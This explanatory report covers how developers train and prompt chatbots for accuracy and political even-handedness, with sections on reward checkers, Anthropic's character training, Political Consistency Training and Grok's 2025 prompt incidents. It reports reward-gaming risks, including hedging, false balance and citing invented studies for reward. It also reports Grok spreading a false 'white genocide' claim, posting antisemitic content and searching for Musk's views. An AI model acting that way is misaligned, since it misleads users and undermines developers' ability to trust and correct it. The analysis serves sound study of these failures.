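All of these methods depend on the checker. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with simple rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and got almost none right. Rules can easily reject a correct answer because of its wording. For example, the answer key for one question states that the singer Lizzo has never won the Grammy for Album of the Year, though she has been nominated twice. The model answered "0", which a language model can recognize as correct but a text-matching program might not.

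Even a moderate error rate in the checker can reverse what the model learns. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one type of question, but the checker rejects a third of its correct answers. Then 40% of its attempts earn +1, so the three-way reward teaches it to abstain. If a model is right 40% of the time and the checker accepts a quarter of its wrong answers, 55% of its attempts earn +1, and it learns to keep guessing.

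Chen and colleagues' checker flags only contradictions, so it can miss a false claim that the retrieved pages don't mention. If no page gives a little-known person's birthday, an invented date would receive the full reward. Checking each claim for support would catch the invented date, but it would also penalize true claims whenever the search missed the right page.

A checker with broader instructions can give accuracy little or no weight. Chen and colleagues tried a reward in which a language model rated each answer's overall quality from 0 to 10. The share of claims in long answers that were wrong rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1.

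Researchers often use a language model to grade the final test too, so a checker's mistakes can also distort the reported results. Wei and colleagues repeated their CRAG evaluation with three different graders and found error rates of 18.2% to 20.2% for TruthRL, so their main result doesn't depend on one grader. Pan and colleagues used a grader that had agreed with human judgments 82.3% of the time in earlier tests, which leaves more doubt about the small differences they report.

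### What OpenAI reports about its own models

These experiments use models with downloadable weights, most of them small. It is less clear how much companies use similar rewards in their products. Most of TruthRL's researchers work at Meta, but their paper is about research models and doesn't show that Meta trains its own chatbot this way.

OpenAI has described its approach in general terms, and none of the three sources cited here says how its training rewards an abstention compared with an error. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* lists the company's methods against hallucination as RLHF, retrieval, external tools such as calculators, and separate fact-checking systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card, a report published with the model, says the company uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to think before they answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview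 GPT-6 Astra* says the company improved how it grades answers during that training, as part of a wider effort on alignment.

On SimpleQA, o4-mini almost always guessed, as models trained with a two-way reward tend to do. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained about half the time, which a three-way reward might have taught it to do. But fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know" or changing the prompt can also make a model abstain more, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine which method OpenAI used.

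## Rewarding even-handed answers

Unlike a question about someone's birthday, the question of whether to raise the minimum wage has no answer key. To reward neutrality, a developer has to describe a neutral answer in words, or write sample answers to compare others with, and then have a language model do the scoring. Anthropic has used written descriptions since early 2024. Phan and colleagues, whose benchmark compares how models treat matched subjects such as Islam and Christianity, use sample answers.

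### Anthropic's written traits

Anthropic calls its method character training. It is a variant of Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, a job that people do in RLHF. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes the process, which first shaped Claude 3:

1. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person.
2. Claude writes messages that a user might send and that are relevant to a trait.
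3. Claude reads the traits and writes several answers to each message.
4. Claude ranks its own answers by how well they fit the traits.
5. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings and uses it to train Claude.

The researchers choose the traits and check how each one changes Claude's behavior, but they don't rate the answers.

In 2025, Anthropic published seven of the traits that concern politics. Under one, Claude should answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Under another, Claude should "provide information or discuss different perspectives without expressing personal opinions" on controversial topics. Suppose Claude's first answer to the minimum-wage question is: "Nobody can live on these starvation wages. Studies find that modest increases cost few jobs, and Congress should act." The answer would fit the first trait better without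 "starvation wages", a phrase that reveals the writer's side. It would fit the second better if the arguments for and against an increase replaced the call for Congress to act.

The sentence about studies should stay. But it also helps one side, so a ranking based only on the first trait might place an answer that plays down the finding higher. Anthropic's other rules are meant to prevent this. Its constitution requires accuracy on politically sensitive topics, and Anthropic calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice".

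The traits can also conflict with Anthropic's list of ideal behaviors. One trait rules out rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views", while the list includes making the best case for most viewpoints on request. Whether Claude should write a stirring essay for a higher minimum wage depends on what counts as "unduly", which Claude decides in practice through its rankings.

In 2024, Anthropic considered and rejected three simpler approaches. Claude could adopt each user's views, but that would be pandering. It could hold "middle" views, but centrism is still a single political position. It could claim to have no opinions, but models pick up leanings in training, so this would make Claude seem more objective than it is. Anthropic preferred a model that is honest about its leanings. The political traits are in some tension with this aim. A model can decline to share an opinion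 without denying that it has one, but if nobody can identify its politics, users have little warning of any leaning that remains.

One of the traits, that Claude should respect traditional values and institutions alongside progressive viewpoints, has also attracted political criticism. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats it as a sign that Anthropic was adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States. The company was under pressure from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who had accused it of promoting liberal ideology (Fortune, 2025). But Anthropic says it has trained on such traits since early 2024, more than a year before the executive order on "woke AI". It also says it revises the traits regularly, and it hasn't dated them individually, so outsiders can't tell when it added this one.

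### What Anthropic hasn't published

Anthropic hasn't released its full list of traits, the rankings, or how much this reward counts relative to others. In slides for a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert calls an interview with Anthropic's Amanda Askell "one of the only public descriptions" of the process.

Anthropic has not published scores for the same model with and without character training. In 2026, it explained that this training builds even-handedness into Claude and that system prompts reinforce it, but it reported only one even-handedness score for each model. People outside the company therefore cannot tell how much of Claude Opus 4.7's 95% score comes from character training, the system prompt or the rest of its training.

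The best public evidence about the technique comes from *Open Character Training* (2025). Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built an open version and used it to give three small models 11 different personas. For each persona, they wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model answered questions with these statements in its prompt, and the small model answered the same questions without the statements. They used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers, then fine-tuned it on 12,000 texts in which it described its own character or talked with a copy of itself.

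To measure the effect, Maiya and colleagues told each model to choose and adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice. A grader model then guessed the choice from the answer. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the same persona. The new character was also harder to break than one created with a system prompt, and the models did about as well as before on general benchmarks.

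These results make it plausible that character training has a lasting effect on Claude. They don't show that it makes a model politically even-handed, because none of the 11 personas was political. The method instilled sycophantic and malicious personas too, so it works for bad traits as well as good ones. It mainly changed the style of the answers. When asked where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of one model all declined, each in its own voice. If training for political traits works the same way, it might remove loaded words from an answer about the minimum wage without changing which studies the answer cites.

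### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues have published their method, Political Consistency Training (PCT), in enough detail to trace how it handles a single answer. PCT uses two sets of about 500 prompts, and each set has its own reward.

The first set trains balanced framing. The researchers started with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and had a language model pick out the topics that divide left from right in US or Western politics. They turned each topic into a prompt of the form "Tell me about the minimum wage." Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote two sample answers to each prompt, called anchors. The researchers told it to write one as a secret left-wing activist who appears neutral and makes no false claims, and the other as a right-wing activist under the same rules. The left anchor on the minimum wage might begin with how inflation erodes low pay, and the right anchor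 with the costs to small businesses.

During training, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, writes its own answers to the prompt. Gemini, now acting as the judge, reads each answer alongside the two anchors and gives it two scores. The framing score runs from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), with 3 as the midpoint. The substance score runs from 0 to 2 and depends on whether the answer uses specific evidence and reaches a real conclusion. A fixed table converts the scores to points:

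| Score | Points for framing | Points for substance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | – |
| 4 | 2 | – |
| 5 | 1 | – |

The reward is the framing points multiplied by the substance points. Suppose Qwen writes four answers about the minimum wage. One is balanced and concludes that the evidence supports small increases better than large ones. The judge gives it 3 for framing and 2 for substance, so it earns 4 × 3 = 12, the highest possible reward. Here are all four, with the advantage that GRPO would calculate for each:

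| Answer | Framing points | Substance points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a qualified conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 | +1.50 |
| Somewhat left-wing, with a firm conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 | +0.12 |
| Balanced, but ends by calling the issue complex | 4 | 1 | 4 | −0.35 |
| Balanced list of facts with no assessment | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.27 |

If the reward added the points, the bare list of facts would still earn 4 out of 7. The reward multiplies them instead, so the list earns 0, and a model can't make up for an empty answer by being perfectly balanced.

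The table also gives the somewhat left-wing answer more points than the balanced one that avoids a conclusion, a choice that some developers would reject. OpenAI's sample answer on taxing the wealthy, which ends by listing things to weigh, might well earn only 4 points. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's targets, a model can draw a conclusion about what the studies show but not about whether to raise the minimum wage. A developer with those targets would have to rewrite the substance scale before using the method.

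The second set of prompts trains the model to help both sides. These prompts ask how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, for example "Tell me how bad a higher minimum wage is for small businesses." A judge scores each answer from 0 to 5. An answer that refuses or merely presents both sides gets −2 points. One that makes the case with specific evidence gets +1, and one that also deals with strong counterarguments in a measured tone gets +2. Calling the policy "catastrophic" limits an otherwise excellent answer to +1.

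Both rewards score each answer separately and, despite the method's name, don't compare the model's answers to two opposing requests. Applying the same standard to both sides is supposed to make the answers consistent. If the judge is more lenient toward one side, the rewards will pass that leniency on to the model.

### Hedging everything and advocating anything

PCT needs both rewards because a model can easily exploit either one alone. If a developer rewarded only balanced framing, the bare list of facts in the table would earn the full reward, and training would favor answers full of caveats. The substance score prevents this on open questions such as "Tell me about the minimum wage." But it doesn't teach the model to follow one-sided instructions, so a model trained only on open questions could still discuss both sides when a user asks for the case against raising the minimum wage.

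A model rewarded only for helpfulness learns instead to advocate whatever the user asks for. Phan and colleagues warn that it could produce exaggerated, manipulative arguments on every subject.

The benchmark's framing score measures differences between paired answers, so advocacy need not lower it if a model exaggerates equally for everyone. In practice, though, models that comply readily seem to comply unevenly. Among the seven commercial models in the main comparison, Mistral Medium 3.5 had the second-highest helpfulness score but the second-lowest framing score. Helpfulness and even framing aren't inherently opposed, since Grok 4.1 Fast led that group on both.

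### Results on Qwen3-14B

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen with GRPO, adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones alone. They then tested it on their benchmark, with GPT-5.5 as the grader instead of Gemini:

| Measure | Before PCT | After PCT |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent framing | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handed pairs on Anthropic's test | 82% | 98% |
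| Refusals on Anthropic's test | 4% | 0% |
| Answers on Anthropic's test that acknowledge opposing views | 39% | 43% |

The trained model scored higher than every commercial model on each of the first three measures. Its framing still wasn't neutral, though the average pair improved from about 1.6 to about 0.8 on the grader's bias scale from 0 to 2.

The helpfulness result may be somewhat inflated, because "Tell me how good" and "Tell me how bad" appear in both the training prompts and the benchmark. But the model did about as well on wordings it hadn't trained on, with helpfulness of 96% when asked to argue a position and 92% when asked for a paragraph. Anthropic's test is stronger evidence, since its prompts are quite different from the training prompts. The model also mentioned opposing views slightly more often than before, so it didn't reach 98% by dropping its caveats.

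Two further tests covered choices that PCT had not trained. In the first, the model chose between outcomes affecting different numbers of people from different groups. The researchers used its choices to estimate how many people from one group it treated as equal to one person from another. Before training, the model valued every other racial group well below white people, typically by a factor of about 38. After training, the factor was about 3. The typical gap between moderates and other political groups fell from a factor of about 28 to about 5. These are large improvements, but the remaining gaps would be indefensible in any real decision.

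In the second test, the model chose between pairs of US policy proposals, and the researchers placed it on a scale with politicians. Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, where Claude Opus 4.7 also was. The politicians' positions are estimates, because a Llama model simulated their choices. Even so, it seems a model can learn to describe both sides much more evenly while still choosing mostly left-wing policies when it has to pick. Phan and colleagues say that PCT targets hidden manipulation in answers, not open political preferences.

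All of these tests use single questions, and in a long conversation a model might still work out the user's politics and adjust to them. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* tested seven consistency training methods other than PCT on models that researchers had deliberately given bad habits. The methods generally made sycophancy worse, which is some reason for caution. Phan and colleagues suggest that their approach could reduce sycophancy if the anchors were a flattering answer and a contrarian one, but they haven't tested this.

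### Who sets the midpoint?

PCT needs no human labels for what is left-wing or right-wing. This makes it cheap, but it also means that the standard of balance comes from Gemini, which writes the anchors and judges the answers.

If one anchor were more extreme than the other, the midpoint that training aims for would shift off center. On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), anchors at −6 and +6 have a midpoint of 0. If Gemini writes a left anchor at −6 but a weaker right anchor at +2, the midpoint moves to −2. Training would then pull the model left of center, and the judge would still rate the result as balanced.

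Phan and colleagues recognized this risk and tested four models as possible anchor writers. GPT-5.5's two answers were different enough to use on only 44.6% of topics. It also refused or reversed 1.9% of the right-wing requests, mostly on race and identity, but none of the left-wing ones. Gemini's anchors were usable on 97.6% of topics, Grok 4.3's on 99.4% and Claude Opus 4.7's on all of them. This check can catch a model that refuses to write for one side. But it measured how far apart the two anchors were, not whether they were equally far from the center, so it could have missed the timid anchor in the example.

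The researchers also had four models grade the finished system, and it scored highest with each of them. Its framing score ranged from 45.2% with DeepSeek as the grader to 61.5% with GPT-5.5. The improvement doesn't depend on using one particular grader, though all four could place the political center in the same spot. Phan and colleagues suggest using anchors that people have written and labeled. A developer could also ask people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of the answers the judge rates as balanced.

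Anthropic's method has the same weakness in a less visible form. Claude ranks its own answers, so if it wrongly treats a left-wing phrase as neutral, it will rank answers containing that phrase too highly. The researchers who check each trait might notice the error, but their own political views could also lead them to miss it.

Gaebler and colleagues make the political choice explicit by building a reward from separately weighted items. In one version, they required every desirable behavior to have a weight of zero or more and every undesirable one a weight of zero or less, except for arguing for liberal positions and arguing for conservative ones. Scoring these two items separately also distinguishes an answer that develops both sides from one that develops neither, whereas PCT's framing scale could give both answers a 3. But Gaebler and colleagues point out that a readable reward doesn't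 determine whose values a model should reflect. They also found that rewarding helpfulness more strongly made some models' answers more liberal, so a developer can't assume that a helpfulness reward is politically neutral.

Phan and colleagues likewise accept that the midpoint on an issue may not be where most people agree. They suggest that developers who want to change a model's policy preferences could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that deliberates before making recommendations. Earlier research simulated such an assembly with language models, but the result again depends on the models' predictions of what people would conclude.

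### Unequal subjects and unequal evidence

Treating two things equally makes sense only if they are comparable, and some pairs in Phan and colleagues' benchmark, such as affirmative action and meritocracy, aren't close equivalents.

This is a bigger problem for the benchmark than for the training. The framing reward never compares affirmative action with meritocracy, because both anchors for a topic are about that topic. But a developer who trained directly on the benchmark's pairs could end up teaching the model to treat unlike subjects the same way.

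Unequal evidence is a more serious problem for the training. Suppose the best studies on one question clearly support a claim that the left usually makes. An accurate answer would then resemble the left anchor more than the right one. If the judge gives it 2 for framing and full marks for substance, it earns 6 points. An answer that plays down the evidence and falls at the midpoint earns 12, so the reward would teach the model false balance.

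Phan and colleagues' method includes partial safeguards against this. The instructions for the anchors forbid incorrect claims, so the midpoint should lie between two slanted selections of facts, not between a fact and a falsehood. The judge's list of 38 biased techniques includes false balance. The researchers also argue that their method acts only on the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and leaves consensus positions alone. That depends on the judge correctly identifying settled questions, which none of their tests measures. A developer could leave settled questions out of the framing prompts, but would have to decide which questions are settled.

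PCT also rewards evidence without checking it. On the second set of prompts, an answer needs specifics such as dates, statistics or court cases to get a positive reward, but the judge isn't instructed to verify them. A model could get the same reward for citing an invented study of the minimum wage as for citing a real one. Chen and colleagues saw wrong claims increase when they used a language model's rating of overall quality as the reward, and the same could happen here. Phan and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy, so it isn't known whether Qwen's more balanced answers were more accurate. One possible remedy is to add a fact-checking counterpart to the substance score, a third factor that drops to zero when web pages contradict the answer.

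## Writing the system prompt

Character training and PCT change a model's weights, which takes a training run. A developer can also change a model's answers within minutes by adding a few sentences to the system prompt that ask for balance or caution. That speed also makes mistakes easy, and xAI had several such problems with Grok in 2025.

### Why an instruction works at once

A model chooses each piece of its answer according to a probability that depends on all the text before it, including the system prompt:

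*P*(next piece, given the system prompt and the conversation so far)

Suppose a developer adds the sentence "Report the evidence first, then give the best arguments on each side" to the system prompt. The weights stay the same, but the added text before the minimum-wage question can change the probability of every word in the model's answer. Post-training makes this effect fairly reliable because it includes examples of the model following instructions. A base model might treat the same sentence as part of an essay assignment and write the assignment's next sentence.

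An instruction can bring out behavior the model has already learned, but asking for accuracy doesn't give it facts it lacks. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3 to give a birthday only if it knew the date, and it still gave three wrong dates.

A developer can write facts directly into the system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that reproduces the model's English prompt, includes a notice that Anthropic suspended two other models for almost three weeks because of US export controls. These events took place in June 2026, after the model's training data ended, and according to the notice, Claude knows about them only from the notice. Someone has to write and update each notice, so this method works for a few pieces of news but not for millions of facts such as people's birthdays.

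The model has to process the system prompt in every conversation, which takes computation, although companies can store the processed beginning and reuse it until the text changes. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that Anthropic puts the current date near the end of the prompt, which suits this kind of reuse. A model may stop following its instructions in a long conversation, so Anthropic's software can add a reminder to the user's message.

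The more instructions a prompt contains, the more likely they are to conflict. Anthropic tells Claude to say when it's uncertain, but also to keep caveats brief. In an answer about the minimum wage, Claude might treat the difference between modest and large increases as a caveat and leave it out, which would mislead the user.

### Anthropic's and xAI's instructions

Anthropic began publishing Claude's system prompts in August 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*), and xAI followed in May 2025. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI on the code-sharing site GitHub, keeps a public collection of prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X.

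The table below paraphrases instructions from Claude Opus 5's prompt of November 9, 2026, and from Grok's prompts of May to July 2025. xAI may have changed its instructions since then.

| Model | Instruction | Target it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Argue for a position on request, presenting it as the case its defenders would make | Making the best case for most viewpoints |
| Claude | End persuasive writing with opposing views or disputes about the evidence | Giving balanced information |
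| Claude | Be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics | Avoiding unsolicited opinions |
| Claude | State settled facts plainly, but add no verdict on contested questions | Accuracy, with several views where there is no consensus |
| Claude | Say when a remembered fact is uncertain, and suggest a web search | Honesty about uncertainty |
| Grok | Be "extremely skeptical" | Truth-seeking |
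| Grok | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Truth-seeking |
| Grok | Don't avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Truth-seeking |
| Grok | Rely on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI | Truth-seeking, without deference to the owner |

These Grok instructions are mostly about doubting other people's claims, while Anthropic also tells Claude to doubt its own memory. Skepticism about the media could make an answer on the minimum wage more accurate if it led the model to check a study instead of a news report about it. But distrust of the news media is more common on the American right than on the left, so telling a model to assume the media are biased may not be politically neutral.

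Anthropic has also written stricter rules for facts that are dangerous to get wrong. Between July and October 2026, it added one about over-the-counter medicine for children. If a parent asks for a dose, Claude should look up the product's label. If it can't search the web, it shouldn't give a number from memory.

The section on even-handedness grew from six paragraphs in July to nine in November. On October 30, four days before the US midterm elections, Anthropic added rules about politicians. If a user asks who a candidate is, Claude should describe the person's background, positions and record, and leave out the arguments of critics and supporters. If the user asks for a critique, Claude should give a full one and then summarize the strongest arguments on the other side in a few sentences. Claude should treat all candidates the same way, so its answers about two candidates may differ only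 where the facts about them differ.

On November 9, Anthropic added a paragraph about helping people decide how to vote. If a user wants advice on a ballot measure to raise the minimum wage and says the survival of small businesses matters most to them, Claude can explain which choice fits that priority. If the user says only "I'm a Republican", Claude shouldn't infer a vote from that. It can name a candidate or a position that matches someone's views, but not a party, and it shouldn't fill out a whole ballot.

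Advice based on a user's priorities is useful, but it could amplify the user's slant, which OpenAI counts as a form of political bias. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by having Claude point out where an option conflicts with the user's priorities as well as where it fits them.

### What a neutrality instruction changes

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested a neutrality instruction in 2025. According to Stanford's business school, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

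The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance. The abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), reports that the models expressed more ambivalence and that people saw the new answers as more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

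These ratings measure how answers seemed to readers. A model could seem more neutral because it presented both sides better, or because it said fewer things that anyone could object to.

Phan and colleagues measured both possibilities when they ran Claude Opus 4.7 with and without Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness:

| Measure | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
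|---|---|---|
| Consistent framing | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 51.6% |

The instructions made the framing more consistent, but they reduced helpfulness by about as much. A request to end persuasive writing with opposing views could have both effects. Claude's essays would become more alike in tone, but this benchmark's grader marks an answer down for giving both sides when the user asked for one. PCT improved both measures on a different model, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

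Anthropic said in 2025 that its system prompt could make "a substantial difference" to Claude's responses, but that the method was not foolproof. Its newer models may need the prompt less to be even-handed. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness on the company's paired prompts without any system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

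The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 similarly reports that even-handedness improved most over Opus 4.8 when the models had no system prompt. The gains were largest on requests to argue for a position, where Opus 4.8 had more often given one side a fuller argument or attached disclaimers to only one side. These results suggest that much of Claude's even-handedness on this test now comes from training, though they don't isolate the effect of character training.

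Other companies that build on Claude through the API have to write their own instructions. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic encourages them to copy its published language on even-handedness or write something comparable.

A general request for neutrality doesn't affect every kind of bias. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models associate good things with themselves more readily than with a rival, and reports that telling ChatGPT and Gemini to be "neutral and unbiased" barely changed the results. One possible reason is that a model can imitate the many balanced essays in its training data but has no obvious way to be balanced in a word-association task.

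### Instructions on safety, uncertainty and length

The September 2026 system card also compares the same model with and without the full prompt that Anthropic uses in its own chatbot. Anthropic calls the model Mythos 5.1 when it runs without the prompt and Fable 5.1 when it runs with it:

| Test | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 94.67% | 99.53% |
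| Harmless requests refused | 0% | 0.34% |
| Long conversations about suicide and self-harm handled appropriately | 60% | 94% |
| Long conversations about elections handled appropriately | 90% | 88% |

The prompt helped most in conversations about self-harm, where the model did poorly without it and Anthropic had written detailed instructions. For example, before release the company added language to stop Claude from describing self-harm as effective. The prompt made little difference in the election conversations, with a two-point drop that is well within the margin of error. The prompt also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

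The effect of instructions about uncertainty seems to depend heavily on training. Wei and colleagues gave Llama the same instruction to admit uncertainty before and after training with the three-way reward, and it abstained about three times as often afterwards. The penalties that Kalai and colleagues announced also made models more cautious, but not cautious enough.

Asking a model for a short answer to a political question can make the answer more one-sided. In a repeat of the Washington Post's test without the 30-word limit, both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave fewer one-sided answers. The Opus 5 prompt partly addresses this by letting Claude decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue and explain why it needs more space.

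An instruction to be brief might also raise or lower accuracy. A shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be wrong, but it leaves less room to correct a false assumption in the question. A developer can test which effect is larger by asking the model the same factual questions with and without the instruction.

### The unauthorized edit in May 2025

In May 2025, Grok's reply bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, often in response to unrelated posts. The phrase refers to the false claim that there is an organized campaign to exterminate the country's white people. xAI blamed an unauthorized edit to the bot's system prompt on May 14.

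Anyone on X could see the replies, but xAI hadn't yet published Grok's prompts, so outsiders couldn't check the explanation by comparing the versions from before and after the edit. xAI also didn't name the person who made the edit.

xAI then put its prompts on GitHub, where users can see earlier versions and what changed. The first published prompts included the instruction to be "extremely skeptical", according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Outsiders could then check xAI's later explanations against the published text, as long as it matched what the product was using.

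### The antisemitic posts in July 2025

In early July, xAI added the instructions about media bias and politically incorrect claims. Within days, the bot was posting antisemitic content and praising Hitler.

xAI attributed these posts mainly to a separate change in the code around the bot, which was live for 16 hours. By its account, the change brought back old instructions and made the bot likely to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. The company said that the underlying language model wasn't the cause. One of the old lines was "You tell it like it is", followed by the remark about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

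Willison couldn't find this line in the published history. xAI's account could still be true, because the code may have inserted the line separately from the published files, or xAI may have failed to publish a version of the prompt it used. In either case, someone who read only the public prompt would not have known all of the bot's instructions.

Outsiders also can't tell how much the published instruction about politically incorrect claims contributed to the antisemitic posts. The instruction allowed such claims only if they were well substantiated, which the posts weren't, but a model may not apply that condition reliably. To separate the instruction's effect from that of the old code, someone would have to run the same model on the same posts with each change alone and then with both. Only xAI had the old code and the model as it was that week.

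xAI's repairs are public. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) traces changes to the reply bot's prompt over a single week. On July 12, the company told the bot never to "parrot the crap from context", which fits its explanation that the bot had been echoing users. It also told the bot to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

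### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week. When users asked for its opinion on a contested subject, the model sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said about it. Users could confirm this themselves because Grok displayed its searches. They could also see that the published prompt didn't tell it to do so.

xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison, is that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it also knew that xAI had made it, so it looked for the views of xAI or Musk in order to match them. A similar problem occurred when users asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, and sometimes found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". One malfunction had thus become source material for another.

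The company added the line about independent analysis to Grok 4's prompt as well, and said that a proper solution would require fixing the model itself. An instruction can discourage a particular search, but the model may still look for its owner's opinion in situations the instruction doesn't cover.

Unlike in the May episode, nobody had asked for this behavior, as far as the public record shows. Grok had a search tool, information about who made it, and a tendency to search for an answer when it had none of its own. Together these could make it repeat one man's political views, even though none of them was a political instruction.

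### Testing each edit

A developer can test an edit by running the same model on the same questions with the old prompt and the new one. If the model, the search tool or the sampling settings change at the same time, the developer can't tell which change affected the results.

The tests need to cover more than the behavior the edit is meant to improve. Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness would have looked like a clear success for Claude Opus 4.7 if the company had measured only consistent framing, and like a failure if it had measured only helpfulness.

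Detecting a small effect requires many test questions. If a model is even-handed on 95% of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, and the pairs behave like independent samples, two runs with the same system prompt could differ by about 1.6 points by chance. A developer who ran the old and new prompts once each therefore couldn't tell whether an edit had changed the score by half a point.

The developer also has to test the model on the full text it receives. According to xAI, the July problem came from code outside the main prompt and depended on posts from other users. Testing only the prompt file with neutral questions would have missed it. For a reply bot, the test set should include hostile threads and extremist posts.

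Outsiders can run some of these tests too. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a way to detect an ideological edit from a model's answers alone. In one experiment, the researchers wrote a version of the published Grok 4 prompt biased toward a conservative Christian worldview, keeping the original structure and tone. Their method appeared to work on this long, realistic prompt as well as on the short ones tried earlier. However, the experiment used only one pair of prompts, and an accidental change might be harder to detect than this deliberate one.

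### Keeping and publishing a record

A dated log of the system prompt lets a developer connect a change in answers to a change in instructions. The log should include the code that assembles the prompt. It should also include sample answers, because companies eventually withdraw old models.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used the same scripted conversations to test Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 4.3 was more willing to take a position with conservative users, and the content of its answers on abortion had also changed. Because Grok 3 was no longer available, the comparison was possible only with saved conversations from February. It doesn't show whether xAI intended the change, or whether the change came from the system prompt or from training.

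How testers score the saved answers also matters. Counting refusals as neutral answers hid the change in Grok from the average score. Testers would have missed the change if they had kept only average scores, without the answers to score again.

Anthropic keeps dated versions of its prompts online, and Willison has built a public archive that highlights the differences between them. The archive shows, for example, that within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic, the company added a long section against reproducing song lyrics. Willison has an OpenAI model summarize the changes because he is concerned that Claude's own prompt could influence its summary.

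Anthropic's record of its system prompts is still incomplete. When Willison asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, its answer included rules that don't appear in the published prompt and mentioned further instructions that the software adds for memory, web search and other features. A chatbot's account of its own settings is weak evidence, but Anthropic says that it doesn't publish the prompts it uses with search turned on, which contain the instructions that matter most for how Claude chooses and cites sources.

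After the July episode, Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes into use. This would keep the published copy up to date, but it wouldn't reveal instructions that other code adds later. To reveal those, a company would have to publish the full assembled prompt, with users' private information removed. US agencies can already ask vendors about system prompts under Vought's memo, but ordinary users depend on what companies choose to publish.

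## Search, banners, filters and fixed refusals

A model can't recall an election deadline that officials set after its training ended, even with instructions in its system prompt to be careful with election facts. Developers therefore also add software outside the model. Search supplies current documents for it to use, and fixed controls add to its answers, replace them or block them.

Suppose a state is voting on a measure to raise the minimum wage. A voter asks a chatbot when registration closes, what the measure would do to jobs, and how to vote on it. The state publishes the deadline, but the effect on jobs is open to dispute, and how to vote depends partly on the voter's values. A control that works well for the first question may be useless or harmful for the other two.

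### When the product searches

In many chatbots, the model decides whether to search. If a question seems to need current information, the model writes a search query instead of an answer. The software runs the search and adds passages from the results to the text the model reads. Like a system prompt, these passages influence the answer but don't determine it.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported how often Claude searched the web when asked about the US midterms. The company wrote more than 200 questions, on subjects such as candidates, voting procedures and election dates, and worded each one three ways. Claude Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of the 600 or so prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. For the rest, roughly 50 and 30 prompts respectively, the models relied on their training, which can't include candidates who entered a race later.

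Anthropic concluded that people asking about the midterms are consistently routed to up-to-date information. The test doesn't show that the answers they get are right, because the search also has to find a page with the current facts, and the model has to report them accurately. Anthropic gave no figures for either step, but if each worked 90% of the time, a model that searched for 95% of questions would give a correct answer based on a search about 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9).

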